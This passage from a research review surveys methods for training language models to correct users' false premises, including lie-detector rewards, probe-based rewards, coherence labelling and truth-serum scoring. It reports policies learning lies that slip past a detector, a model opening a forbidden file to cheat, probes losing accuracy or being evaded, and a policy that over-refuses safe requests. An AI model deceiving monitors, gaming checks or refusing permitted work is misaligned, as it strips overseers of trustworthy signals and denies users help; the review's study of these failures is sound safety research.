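They trained policies on the labels in two ways. *Off-policy* training, here using DPO, makes the preferred answer in each labelled pair more likely relative to the other. The policy doesn't write any answers of its own. In *on-policy* training, here using GRPO, a reward model first learns to predict the labels. The policy then writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

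With on-policy training, more than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. With off-policy training, the share stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained policies show the contrast:

| Training | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
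| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, sometimes because the background contained instructions to lie, so the two mostly honest policies improved on it.

Nearly all of the deceptive policy's answers scored below the detector's alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A developer who lowered the threshold after training would therefore catch many of the deceptive answers but also get more false alarms. The developer would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

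### Why a 70% detection rate wasn't enough

If the detector catches a lie with probability *t*, the lie earns on average

−1 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*

Telling the truth always earns 1, so lying earns more only if *t* is below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, an average lie earns −0.1. A policy that lied without regard to the detector would earn much more by telling the truth, yet the on-policy models lied at this detection rate.

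The average hides differences between lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some lies are much easier to catch than others:

| Kind of lie | Share of the policy's lies at first | Caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to catch | 75% | 90% | −0.7 |
| Hard to catch | 25% | 10% | 1.7 |
| All lies | 100% | 70% | −0.1 |

Lies that are hard to detect earn more reward than the truth. A policy that tries eight answers per question will produce some of these lies by chance, and training will reinforce them. Off-policy training compares only one fixed pair of answers per question, so the policy finds it hard to learn what the successful lies have in common and mostly learns the labellers' average preference. At a detection rate of 82%, the labels favour the lie in about 23% of pairs, not far from the 15% deception rate in the table of trained policies.

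On-policy training mostly failed to find the hard-to-catch lies when the detector caught 90% of lies, although by this reasoning it should have found them. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model is part of the reason. When few lies escape detection, the reward model has few examples of them to learn from, so it can't reward them reliably. They tested this by training a reward model on the exact rewards instead of on noisy comparisons, and the policy then needed a higher detection rate before it became honest.

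It is slightly worrying that this safety depends on the reward model learning poorly. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could raise the detection rate a developer needs. But larger models also make detection easier. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. Trained policies of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

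The penalty for drifting from the starting model also had a large effect. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty left about 90% of answers as undetected lies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. When the detector caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty helped here because the starting model was mostly honest. If a policy has already learned to let false premises pass, the penalty will tend to preserve that habit.

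### Expert checks and false alarms

The scheme used a lot of expert time. When the detector caught 80% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers, the formula from Cundy and Gleave gives about 54,600 expert labels for 120,000 answers. An expert who checked the same number of answers at random would catch 45.5% of the lies. A lie would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.455, or about 0.64, on average, which is still less than a truthful answer would earn. Random checks also have no blind spot that a policy could learn to exploit.

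So in an experiment where half the answers were lies, the detector may not have been needed. It becomes useful when lies are rare. If only 5% of answers were lies, a detector with the same error rates would send about 5% of answers to the expert and still catch 80% of the lies. The same number of random checks would catch 5% of the lies, so a lie would earn an average reward of 1.85.

Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising every flagged answer without expert review. In preliminary runs, policies were mostly honest when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies. Deception rose again when it caught more than 90%, perhaps because the detector then also flagged many truthful answers, and the reward model learned more from these false alarms about what triggers the detector. Catching more lies can therefore increase deception if nobody reviews the flags, which is a serious concern for medical premises,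 where false alarms are common.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar danger in rewarding the honest answer too generously. In one of their tasks, models decided whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" earned a payment *b* that didn't depend on any check, so a model that said it about a faulty program was bluffing. The answer "buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If it can do this with probability *p*, the honest answer on a faulty program pays more than the bluff when

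*pr* / *b* > 1

No run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Another task used logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model could bluff by claiming without proof that the statement follows, while the honest answer was rewarded only if it included a complete list of what does follow. Some runs just below the threshold stayed honest on these puzzles because the model got better at writing such lists before bluffing became dominant. When Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with random rewards that had the same average at the start, every run below the threshold ended in bluffing.

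The average payoff is therefore a good guide only to how the starting policy will fare. During training, honest answers became more successful in the logic puzzles, but lies became more successful with the lie detector.

When the ratio *pr*/*b* reached 3, both code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, a developer who rewards corrections too heavily could teach a policy to tell users that their sound questions rest on false premises.

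### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. They used probes in the reward at every step of on-policy training. One probe marked each factual claim in an answer, and another estimated whether the claim was made up. If a claim seemed made up, they prompted the policy in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct it. A third probe then scored retractions, and a fourth scored corrections.

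The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. Training can't change that copy, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for clarity and relevance, so that garbled text with a high probe score would still get a low reward.

They report that the complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that came from using the probes after training as well:

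| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy made fewer false claims in its first answer | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer led to fewer false claims later in it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fixed the claims themselves | 13 |

The relevant figure for a developer who wants to train the policy and then deploy it alone is 10. That is still a real improvement, because the trained policy made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't just become more cautious. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the original model's.

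Another comparison is more encouraging about using a policy's hidden knowledge. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 attempts at fixing each false claim, then chose the best using either the reward probes or the model's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. The model's activations seem to contain information about which corrections are good that its ratings don't reflect.

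The probes' training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web. A weaker judge could have labelled only the easier claims. Gemini also graded the final results. Using the trained probes for 300 steps of training cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade everything.

### Gradients through the probe

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared the ways of reading the policy in one experiment. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file that the model was told not to open. Within ten updates of ordinary on-policy training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time.

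Fel and colleagues then subtracted from the reward a probe's score for this cheating. They computed the score on the policy in training, with and without gradients, and on a separate frozen model. All three versions nearly eliminated the cheating, and by the end the policy solved 96 to 98% of the problems without opening the file. Some of those solutions probably came from spotting a pattern, since the target was always the lowest number in the range. Simply discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs.

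The versions differed in what happened to the probe. In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and a Llama model to give fewer harmful answers, and found much the same:

| Accuracy of the probe | Cheating | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| After training with gradients through the probe | 0.57 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| After training without them | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
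| After training with gradients, new probe | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

The figures for cheating are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on cheating and the accuracy on permitted behaviour. The figures for harmful answers are AUROC. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

The probe's score dropped to 0.57 because training had changed the activations, not because the policy had learned to cheat unnoticed. The policy had almost stopped cheating, and the old probe no longer worked even on examples of cheating written by the original model. The developer has therefore lost one way of noticing if the cheating returns. Fitting a new linear probe restored the accuracy, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different direction. In one longer run on harmful answers, the old probe fell to 0.30, which means it usually rated harmful answers as safer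 than harmless ones.

With a weaker judge, the developer would also have to repeat the expert test for popular belief on each new probe.

Wehner and Fritz found a smaller difference when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. A probe that chose the preferred answer in each pair kept an AUROC of 0.977 after off-policy training. In a different kind of training, where gradients passed through the probe, its lowest AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 in a run without the penalty. They ran each version only once, so the differences may be noise. They also cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which policies learned to evade ordinary linear probes, but probes that use attention or take the highest score in a text were harder to evade.

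Probes for general deception may be harder to restore than probes for one task. Bottman and Oblomkov cite an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) on models trained to write code. New probes trained on code still separated honest solutions from ones that gamed the tests, but new probes for general deception did much worse. So a developer would probably do better with a new probe for false premises than with one for general deception.

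Using a frozen copy protects the probe, but the policy's answers can still get worse. In the experiment on harmful answers, rewards from a frozen copy lowered the harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the policy also refused 14 to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, it wrote repeated refusals and long moralising passages, which the probe rated as harmless. A policy rewarded for exposing false premises could similarly learn to dispute nearly everything users assume.

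### Penalising the influence of sycophancy

Fel and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the false-premise problem. They measured sycophancy by how often a model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user insisted that the answer was wrong. Off-policy training on a standard set of preference pairs made OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic, although fewer than 1% of the pairs showed signs of sycophancy when a model checked them.

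Adding a probe's score to the reward and removing suspicious pairs each reduced sycophancy here only about as much as training more slowly would have, with a similar loss of the other benefits. Fel and colleagues suspect the model was learning from a slight overall difference between the preferred and rejected answers that wasn't obvious in any single answer.

They had more success with a penalty on how much the model's preference between two answers depended on sycophancy. Let *z* be the activations, *v* a direction that represents sycophancy, and *s* the model's preference for one answer over the other. The most successful version penalised the square of

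(∇*s* · *v*)(*z* · *v*)

The first factor measures how much the preference would change if the activations moved slightly towards sycophancy. The second measures how far they already point that way. The penalty is small if the model doesn't use the direction, even when it can still recognise sycophancy. With this penalty, the model kept nearly all the benefits of the training and stayed about as sycophantic as before. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

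Gradients did pass through the policy's activations here, but the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931. So training through the activations doesn't always ruin a probe, at least when the penalty is on the use of a property rather than its presence.

This is good evidence that developers can keep preference training from making a model give in more often, but it doesn't test whether the model uses its knowledge. A model that changes a wrong answer after a challenge also counts as sycophantic, so a stubborn model would score well too. The method needs only a direction for sycophancy, so it could make the policy less eager to agree without making it better at recognising that muscle doesn't turn into fat.

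### A reward for correcting false premises

A probe on a frozen copy of the policy, used without gradients, is probably the most suitable design for false premises. It draws on the policy's knowledge instead of the judge's, and training can't alter the activations it reads.

False premises also allow a precaution that wasn't possible with the lie detector, which read answers that a policy could learn to word differently. The policy doesn't write the user's question, so a developer could turn the premise into a neutral statement, give it to the frozen copy, and have the probe score it before the policy answers. The reward would drop only if the probe had flagged the premise and the answer accepted it. This is the penalty that Shapira and colleagues recommend, with a probe to identify the false stances. The judge would only have to decide whether the answer accepts the premise, which doesn't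 require knowing any physiology.

The policy could still learn which premises the probe misses. Suppose the judge recognises none of the false premises and scores acceptance 0.3 higher than correction, and accepting a flagged premise costs 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.78, a probe that catches 80% of the false premises also flags about 40% of the sound ones:

| Premise | Flagged | Average gain from accepting it |
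|---|---|---|
| False | 80% | 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Sound | 40% | 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 |

A policy that acts on its own estimate of what is true earns the most reward by correcting the false premises and accepting the sound ones. Even a poor probe gives this decent result because the policy can already distinguish the two. If the penalty were 1 instead of 0.5, accepting a sound premise would lose 0.1 on average, and the policy would earn more by disputing everything.

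But a policy that can predict the probe's flags earns even more reward. Given 1,000 questions, 100 of which have a false premise, it would accept the 20 false premises the probe misses and dispute the 360 sound ones the probe flags. It may well learn to do this, since it began as a copy of the model the probe reads and its own activations contain much the same information.

A better probe leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. With an AUROC of 0.95, the same policy would still accept 20 false premises but dispute only about 63 sound ones. An expert who reviewed the 143 flagged premises could clear those 63. Occasional expert checks of unflagged premises would also make it riskier for the policy to accept the 20 that the probe misses.

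The probe may be the hardest part. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught 91% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful answers, which takes an AUROC of about 0.995 if the scores are normally distributed. Those lies contradicted facts in the prompt, so the detector didn't have to depend on the model's world knowledge. The truth probes that Ying and colleagues tested on sycophantic lies reached an AUROC of only about 0.55. Scoring the premise as a neutral statement should help, because the frozen copy then has no user to defer to.

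None of these experiments trained a policy with a probe's reading of a user's false premise. Prasad and colleagues list sycophancy only as a subject for future work. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trains on questions that contain a user's factual error, but its main reward is for factually correct answers, so a developer needs a judge who already knows those answers.

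## Rewards computed from the policy's own answers

A developer without such a judge can still compare the policy's answers with each other. The policy might give a timeline for muscle turning into fat in one answer and deny in another that one tissue can become another, or it might correct the false premise in three answers out of ten. A program can detect these inconsistencies and compute a reward from them without anyone deciding which answer is true.

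### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which trains a model on labels that the model produced itself. It starts with a pretrained (base) model and a set of unlabelled claims. It then searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

*U* = α × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − *I*

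Here *x*ᵢ is a claim, *y*ᵢ is its label, and *I* counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The sum measures *mutual predictability*. To compute it, the program hides each label in turn, shows the model all the others, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. The weight α is usually 50.

Suppose the claims are that spiders have eight legs, that spiders have six legs, that muscle turns into fat, and that muscle doesn't turn into fat. The contradiction rule requires opposite labels within each pair. If the spider claims are labelled correctly, a model that knows physiology will predict correct labels for the muscle claims too, so labelling "muscle turns into fat" as true lowers the score. Without the contradiction rule, the search could label every claim true, which would make each label easy to predict from the rest.

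Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises *U*, and sometimes keeps one that lowers *U* so that it doesn't get stuck. With the published settings, the chance of keeping a change that lowers *U* by 5 falls from 61% at the start to about 2% by the thousandth step. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

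They compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on other labels and with CCS probes. The tasks were judging answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, checking solutions to school math problems, picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and guessing which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | ICM | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
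| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowd-workers) |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | Not tested | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

People got only about 60% of the blog posts right, so on that task ICM brought out an ability that a human judge lacked.

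The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to false premises. The search mostly found the truth, even though labelling claims by popular belief would also have been fairly coherent. It did worse on an 8-billion-parameter model than on the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, so its success probably depends on how much the model knows. The model may also have seen some of these public questions in pretraining, although it scored only about 60% when Wen and colleagues asked it directly. No user stated an opinion in these tests, and a pretrained model hasn't yet had the training that rewards deference.

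Another test by Wen and colleagues complicates the contrast between random and systematic errors in weak labels. They randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels. Models did better with ICM's labels as examples than with the randomly flipped ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. That makes them useful for bringing out what a model knows, but also suggests that their errors follow the model's misconceptions.

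### An assistant trained without human labels

To turn these labels into a reward, Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM that can handle long conversations. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has that model relabel the part it didn't see. They used it to label which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They then trained a reward model on the labels, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to score well on it.

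On average, this assistant did about as well as one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants. If that model gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, an assistant that accepts false premises could score well, so the comparison isn't a test of sycophancy.

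The reward models were less evenly matched. With 5,000 pairs each, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult sets of comparisons, the human-label model was right 66% of the time, while most of the others were close to guessing. Good human labels still helped on some hard questions, but in the false-premise problem the judge can't supply them.

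### Coherent labels that aren't true

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with quality, and ICM did no better than guessing.

For false premises, the greater danger is that ICM finds a prominent concept other than truth. If the developer runs ICM on conversations in which users state their opinions, the rule "true if the user believes it" makes every label easy to predict. This rule would satisfy mutual predictability, which ICM includes partly because methods like CCS can find the wrong property.

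The contradiction rule offers a defence against deference to individual users. The developer could pair a user who insists that muscle turns into fat with another who insists that it doesn't. Agreeing with both would produce contradictory labels, which the search would have to repair. A judge can write such pairs without knowing any physiology. But the labels could still follow popular belief, which stays the same whoever is asking.

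Popular beliefs can also make each other more predictable. People who think that muscle turns into fat may also think that exercise turns fat back into muscle. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives a simple example of how a pair of related choices can be more coherent than a pair whose choices are individually more likely. Someone has a 30% chance of putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is the most likely choice for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, but the chance of that combination is only 17.5%, so the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both.

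*Coherence* here means the log-probability of a whole set of answers, computed by adding the answers one at a time and conditioning each on those before it. ICM's mutual predictability is similar but conditions each label on all the others. The more coherent a set of answers is, the fewer bits a computer needs to describe it. Favouring coherence is therefore a form of *regularisation*, which means preferring simple explanations so that a model doesn't merely memorise its training examples.

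Their theory also limits how far accuracy on checked answers can differ from accuracy on all answers. If the whole set takes *B* bits to describe and someone has checked *N* answers, then with probability 1 − δ,

difference ≤ √[(2*B* + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2*N*)]

With 10,000 checked answers and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points if *B* is 100, and about 32 if *B* is 1,000. So coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy without checked answers. The checker must also pick the questions at random from the whole set. A judge who can check claims about spiders but not about muscle can't check such a sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover the premises the judge needs help with.

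Another theorem supports using a pretrained model to measure coherence, because the guaranteed minimum accuracy rises as the model's probabilities get closer to the process that produces the correct answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* warns that the method with the best guaranteed minimum may not perform best in practice, and includes no comparison with other kinds of regularisation.

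Its early experiments still suggest that a weak judge could help detect deception in mathematics it can't follow. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard problems and, when instructed, wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions, so using that probability as the score would have rewarded deception. But honest solutions to related problems helped the model predict one another more than deceptive ones did, and a score based on this favoured the honest solutions.

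In another experiment, a small model repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 school mathematics problems to make them fit together. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. In preliminary runs, the process sometimes settled on answers that were highly coherent and mostly wrong.

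### Answers more common than predicted

The *Bayesian Truth Serum* compares answers to a single question. Dražen Prelec proposed it in 2004 for surveys where nobody can check the answers. Each respondent answers and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train models against sycophancy. The policy writes 64 responses to the same prompt, which contains a question and the user's opinion. Each response gives a true-or-false answer and a predicted percentage. The response's reward is

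ln(*s*ₖ / *m*ₖ) + Σⱼ *s*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ)

Here *k* is the response's answer, *s*ₖ is the share of the group that gave that answer, and *m*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that the group predicted for it. *p*ⱼ is the share that the response predicted for each answer *j*. The first term is the *information score*. The second is the *prediction score*, which is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

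Suppose ten responses either accept or reject the premise that muscle turns into fat. The table gives their information scores only:

| Answers | Group's prediction | Rejecting earns | Accepting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 reject, 3 accept | 50% reject | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| 3 reject, 7 accept | 50% accept | −0.51 | 0.34 |
| 3 reject, 7 accept | 85% accept | 0.69 | −0.19 |

In the first group, where seven of ten reject and the group predicted 50%, rejecting earns ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. If seven accept instead and the prediction is still 50%, accepting earns 0.34. But if seven accept and the group predicted 85% acceptance, rejecting earns ln(0.3/0.15) = 0.69. Two groups with identical answers can thus reward opposite sides, so the reward favours the true answer only if the group underestimates how many will give it. Mytsyk and colleagues need three assumptions to show that honest answers earn more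 on average.

The analysis treats each response as a respondent with a private view of the answer. It assumes that these views are independent draws from the policy's own beliefs, that respondents share the same expectations about how those beliefs vary between questions, and that each respondent's view is informative about the others' views. It also assumes that a fixed share of respondents, λ, give the user's view whatever they privately think, and that the rest report honestly.

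A hypothetical example shows how these assumptions help. On half of all questions, 90% of respondents privately reject the premise, and on the other half only 10% do. A respondent who rejects the premise is probably facing the first kind of question, so it should expect 82% of private views to match its own. Suppose that half of the respondents follow the user, who accepts the premise, regardless of their private views, and that everyone takes this into account. Those who privately reject the premise then predict that 41% of answers will reject it, and those who privately accept it predict 9%.

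| Private views | Answers that reject | Predicted (geometric mean) | Rejecting earns | Accepting earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reject | 45% | 35% | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| 10% reject | 5% | 10% | −0.74 | 0.09 |

If the policy mostly knows that the premise is false, rejecting it gets a higher reward, even though most of the answers accept it and a majority vote would have rewarded them. But if the policy mostly believes the muscle story, accepting it gets a higher reward, and training will reinforce the mistake.

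Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, following the user earns less on average across questions than reporting one's private view. Following the user can still earn more on a particular question. In their example, 90% of private views match the user's while predictions are close to 50%, and following the user earns 0.59 compared with 0.37 for honest reporting. They consider such cases the least harmful because the policy already agrees with the user. That is fair if the aim is only to stop deference, but a user who asked about muscle would still get a false answer.

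They also prove that a group can't raise its information score by agreeing in advance on how to answer. A group that always reports the opposite of its views earns as much as an honest one, although a policy that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up doing this. If every response accepts the premise and predicts with full confidence that the others will too, they all earn zero. Training then has nothing to reinforce, so a policy that has completely stopped correcting a premise won't start again.

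None of the theorems shows that training actually reduces sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues tested this on 1,000 true-or-false questions about science, health, common myths and other subjects, using 800 for training and 100 for the final test. They asked SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, each test question with and without the user's opinion. With training, the share of answers that differed between the two versions fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 percentage points.

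### What drives the improvement

They repeated the experiment with parts of the reward missing, with other rewards from the same family, and with methods that learn from correct answers:

| Training | Needs correct answers? | Change in share of answers that flip | Change in accuracy with user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | −19.0 points | +13 points |
| Information score only | No | +24.5 points | −29 points |
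| Prediction score only | No | −13.6 points | +11 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | −15.0 points | +14 points |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | No | +11.3 points | −13 points |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | −18.0 points | +17 points |
| Synthetic examples | Yes | −23.0 points | +22 points |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | −21.0 points | +19 points |
| SMART | Yes | −5.8 points | 0 points |

With only the information score, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the policy ended up giving the same answer to almost everything. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, as in training, this policy almost never changed its answer under pressure, so it would have looked honest by that measure alone.

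The prediction score, by contrast, doesn't depend on the response's own answer, so in theory it shouldn't reduce sycophancy. Yet by itself it worked nearly as well as the full reward, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement on this test. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the training prompt may have discouraged agreement by telling the policy that surprisingly common answers earn more, but they didn't test this.

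*Peer Truth Serum* rewards a response for matching another response, and the reward is larger if the shared answer has been rare in the past. It doesn't require predictions. The robust version of the Bayesian Truth Serum has stronger guarantees in small groups but doesn't give a larger reward for rare answers, and it made sycophancy worse. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the larger reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy. The robust version's rewards are also noisier, which could explain its failure equally well.

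Rewarding rare answers might teach a policy to dispute sound premises. Accuracy without the user's opinion dropped only 2 points, which is reassuring, but about half the correct answers in this test were "true". Sound premises are far more common than that in real questions, so even a small bias towards rejection would matter.

The main result also comes from the model that improved most. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size showed no significant change on the true-or-false questions. Phi-3 improved significantly only when the prompt asked for a prediction. The researchers had used correct answers to choose which version of Phi-3 to keep, and they trained each version only once.

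They came closer to testing false premises with a modified version of SYCON-Bench, where the model must choose between two options over five turns while a user pushes back. After training, SmolLM3 held its position for 0.785 more turns on average across debates, stereotypes and false premises. A model can do well on debates and stereotypes just by never changing its answer. On false premises, that strategy would average about 2.5 turns, while the trained Phi-3 averaged 2.96.

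The Bayesian Truth Serum also used roughly eighty times as much compute as training on synthetic examples, which worked slightly better. The synthetic examples need correct answers, but a weaker judge could supply 800 of those for easy questions. The extra compute would be worthwhile if honesty learned from easy labels failed to carry over to premises the judge can't check. Nobody has compared the two methods on such premises.

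The method could be better suited to popular misconceptions because the prompt asks what percentage of *people* would answer "true", while the reward compares this prediction with the policy's own responses. A policy that knows the muscle story is popular might predict 85% acceptance, as in the last row of the ten-response table, and rejecting the story would then earn a high reward. The effect would probably fade, because training also rewards predictions that match the group's real answers. If the predictions start out too low, the reward favors accepting the story instead. For example, if the policy predicts 20% acceptance and deference raises the real figure to 60%, accepting earns ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this to raise sycophancy early in training, and it did rise temporarily in four of the five runs that used some form of the score.

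### Predictions across models

The policy doesn't have to predict its own answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give that job to a separate model, the *expert*, which may know much less than the models it scores. The method belongs to a family called *peer prediction*, which also includes the Bayesian Truth Serum. To score answer *A*, the expert estimates the probability of another model's answer *B* with and without having read *A*:

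score = log P(*B* | *A*) − log P(*B*)

If reading *A* raises the probability the expert assigns to *B* from 1% to 4%, the reward for *A* is ln 4, or about 1.39. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, so an informed answer should help the expert predict even uninformed answers, and should help more than a misleading answer would.

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions on 85 subjects, and used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score the answers. Training the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

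When the scores were used only to detect deception, the method worked better as the gap between the expert and the other models grew, even when those models were more than 100 times larger. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The method's success is a rare encouraging result for a judge who knows much less than the policy. But the deceptive models lied because a prompt told them to, and in the training experiment three of the four copies had no such instruction.

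A user's false premise could affect every copy at once. Suppose all of them read the muscle question and most give a timeline. Reading one timeline helps the expert predict another, so timelines earn high scores. A correction helps less and may earn a negative score. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for the case where a single model departs from honesty while the others stay honest, and they leave collusion as an open problem. Copies that defer to the same user give correlated answers, much as colluding copies would, even though they aren't conspiring.

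The developer might break this correlation by giving half the copies a message from a user who believes the muscle story and the other half a message from a user who doubts it. Deference would then push the two groups toward opposite answers, while knowledge of physiology would push both toward the same one. None of these experiments tried this, and it wouldn't help with a misconception that the copies hold without prompting.

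### Misconceptions that every sample shares

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) state the general objection in their title, *Consensus is not verification*. As Mytsyk and colleagues summarise the paper, polling models gives no consistent gain in accuracy and can amplify their shared misconceptions. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) similarly reports that some groups of small models that talk to each other reach confident agreement on false claims.

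Agreement can still be useful when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models assessed 12 candidate solutions to each reasoning problem. On all seven benchmarks, choosing the solution by their consensus worked better than taking the most common answer among the candidates, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes this to differences between the models' errors, and finds that the errors they share limit how far consensus can reduce the error rate. Suppose each model misjudges 20% of premises, and half of those are premises that every model misjudges. Adding models can bring the majority's error rate down towards 10%, but no lower.

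Rewarding surprisingly common answers instead of agreement helps if some responses are still right. When three of ten responses reject the muscle story and the group expected fewer, the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards the three. If all ten accept it, there is no rejection to reward. If they also expected to agree, they get the same reward as ten responses that confidently accept a true premise. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve the error if the model's beliefs were wrong.

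ICM could in principle do slightly better because it compares many claims. If the policy accepts both the muscle story and the fact that one kind of tissue can't become another, the search might reject the story because the two conflict. But it could instead remove the conflict by labelling the true claims false. ICM's contradiction rules are very simple, such as allowing only one of two different answers to be true, so the model itself would have to detect the conflict. A model can also be consistent but wrong about a subject, as *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) notes in its tests of models' claims about films and books.

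A developer therefore needs outside evidence to find out which misconceptions the policy shares. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* recommends testing a group of models on known falsehoods before relying on it, and these could include the misconceptions set aside to test for judge simulation. Models trained on different data may also disagree about a claim that copies of one policy all accept, and a specialist could review those disagreements first. But if all the models learned the same myth from the same websites, they won't disagree about it, and only checking a textbook or asking a specialist will reveal the error.
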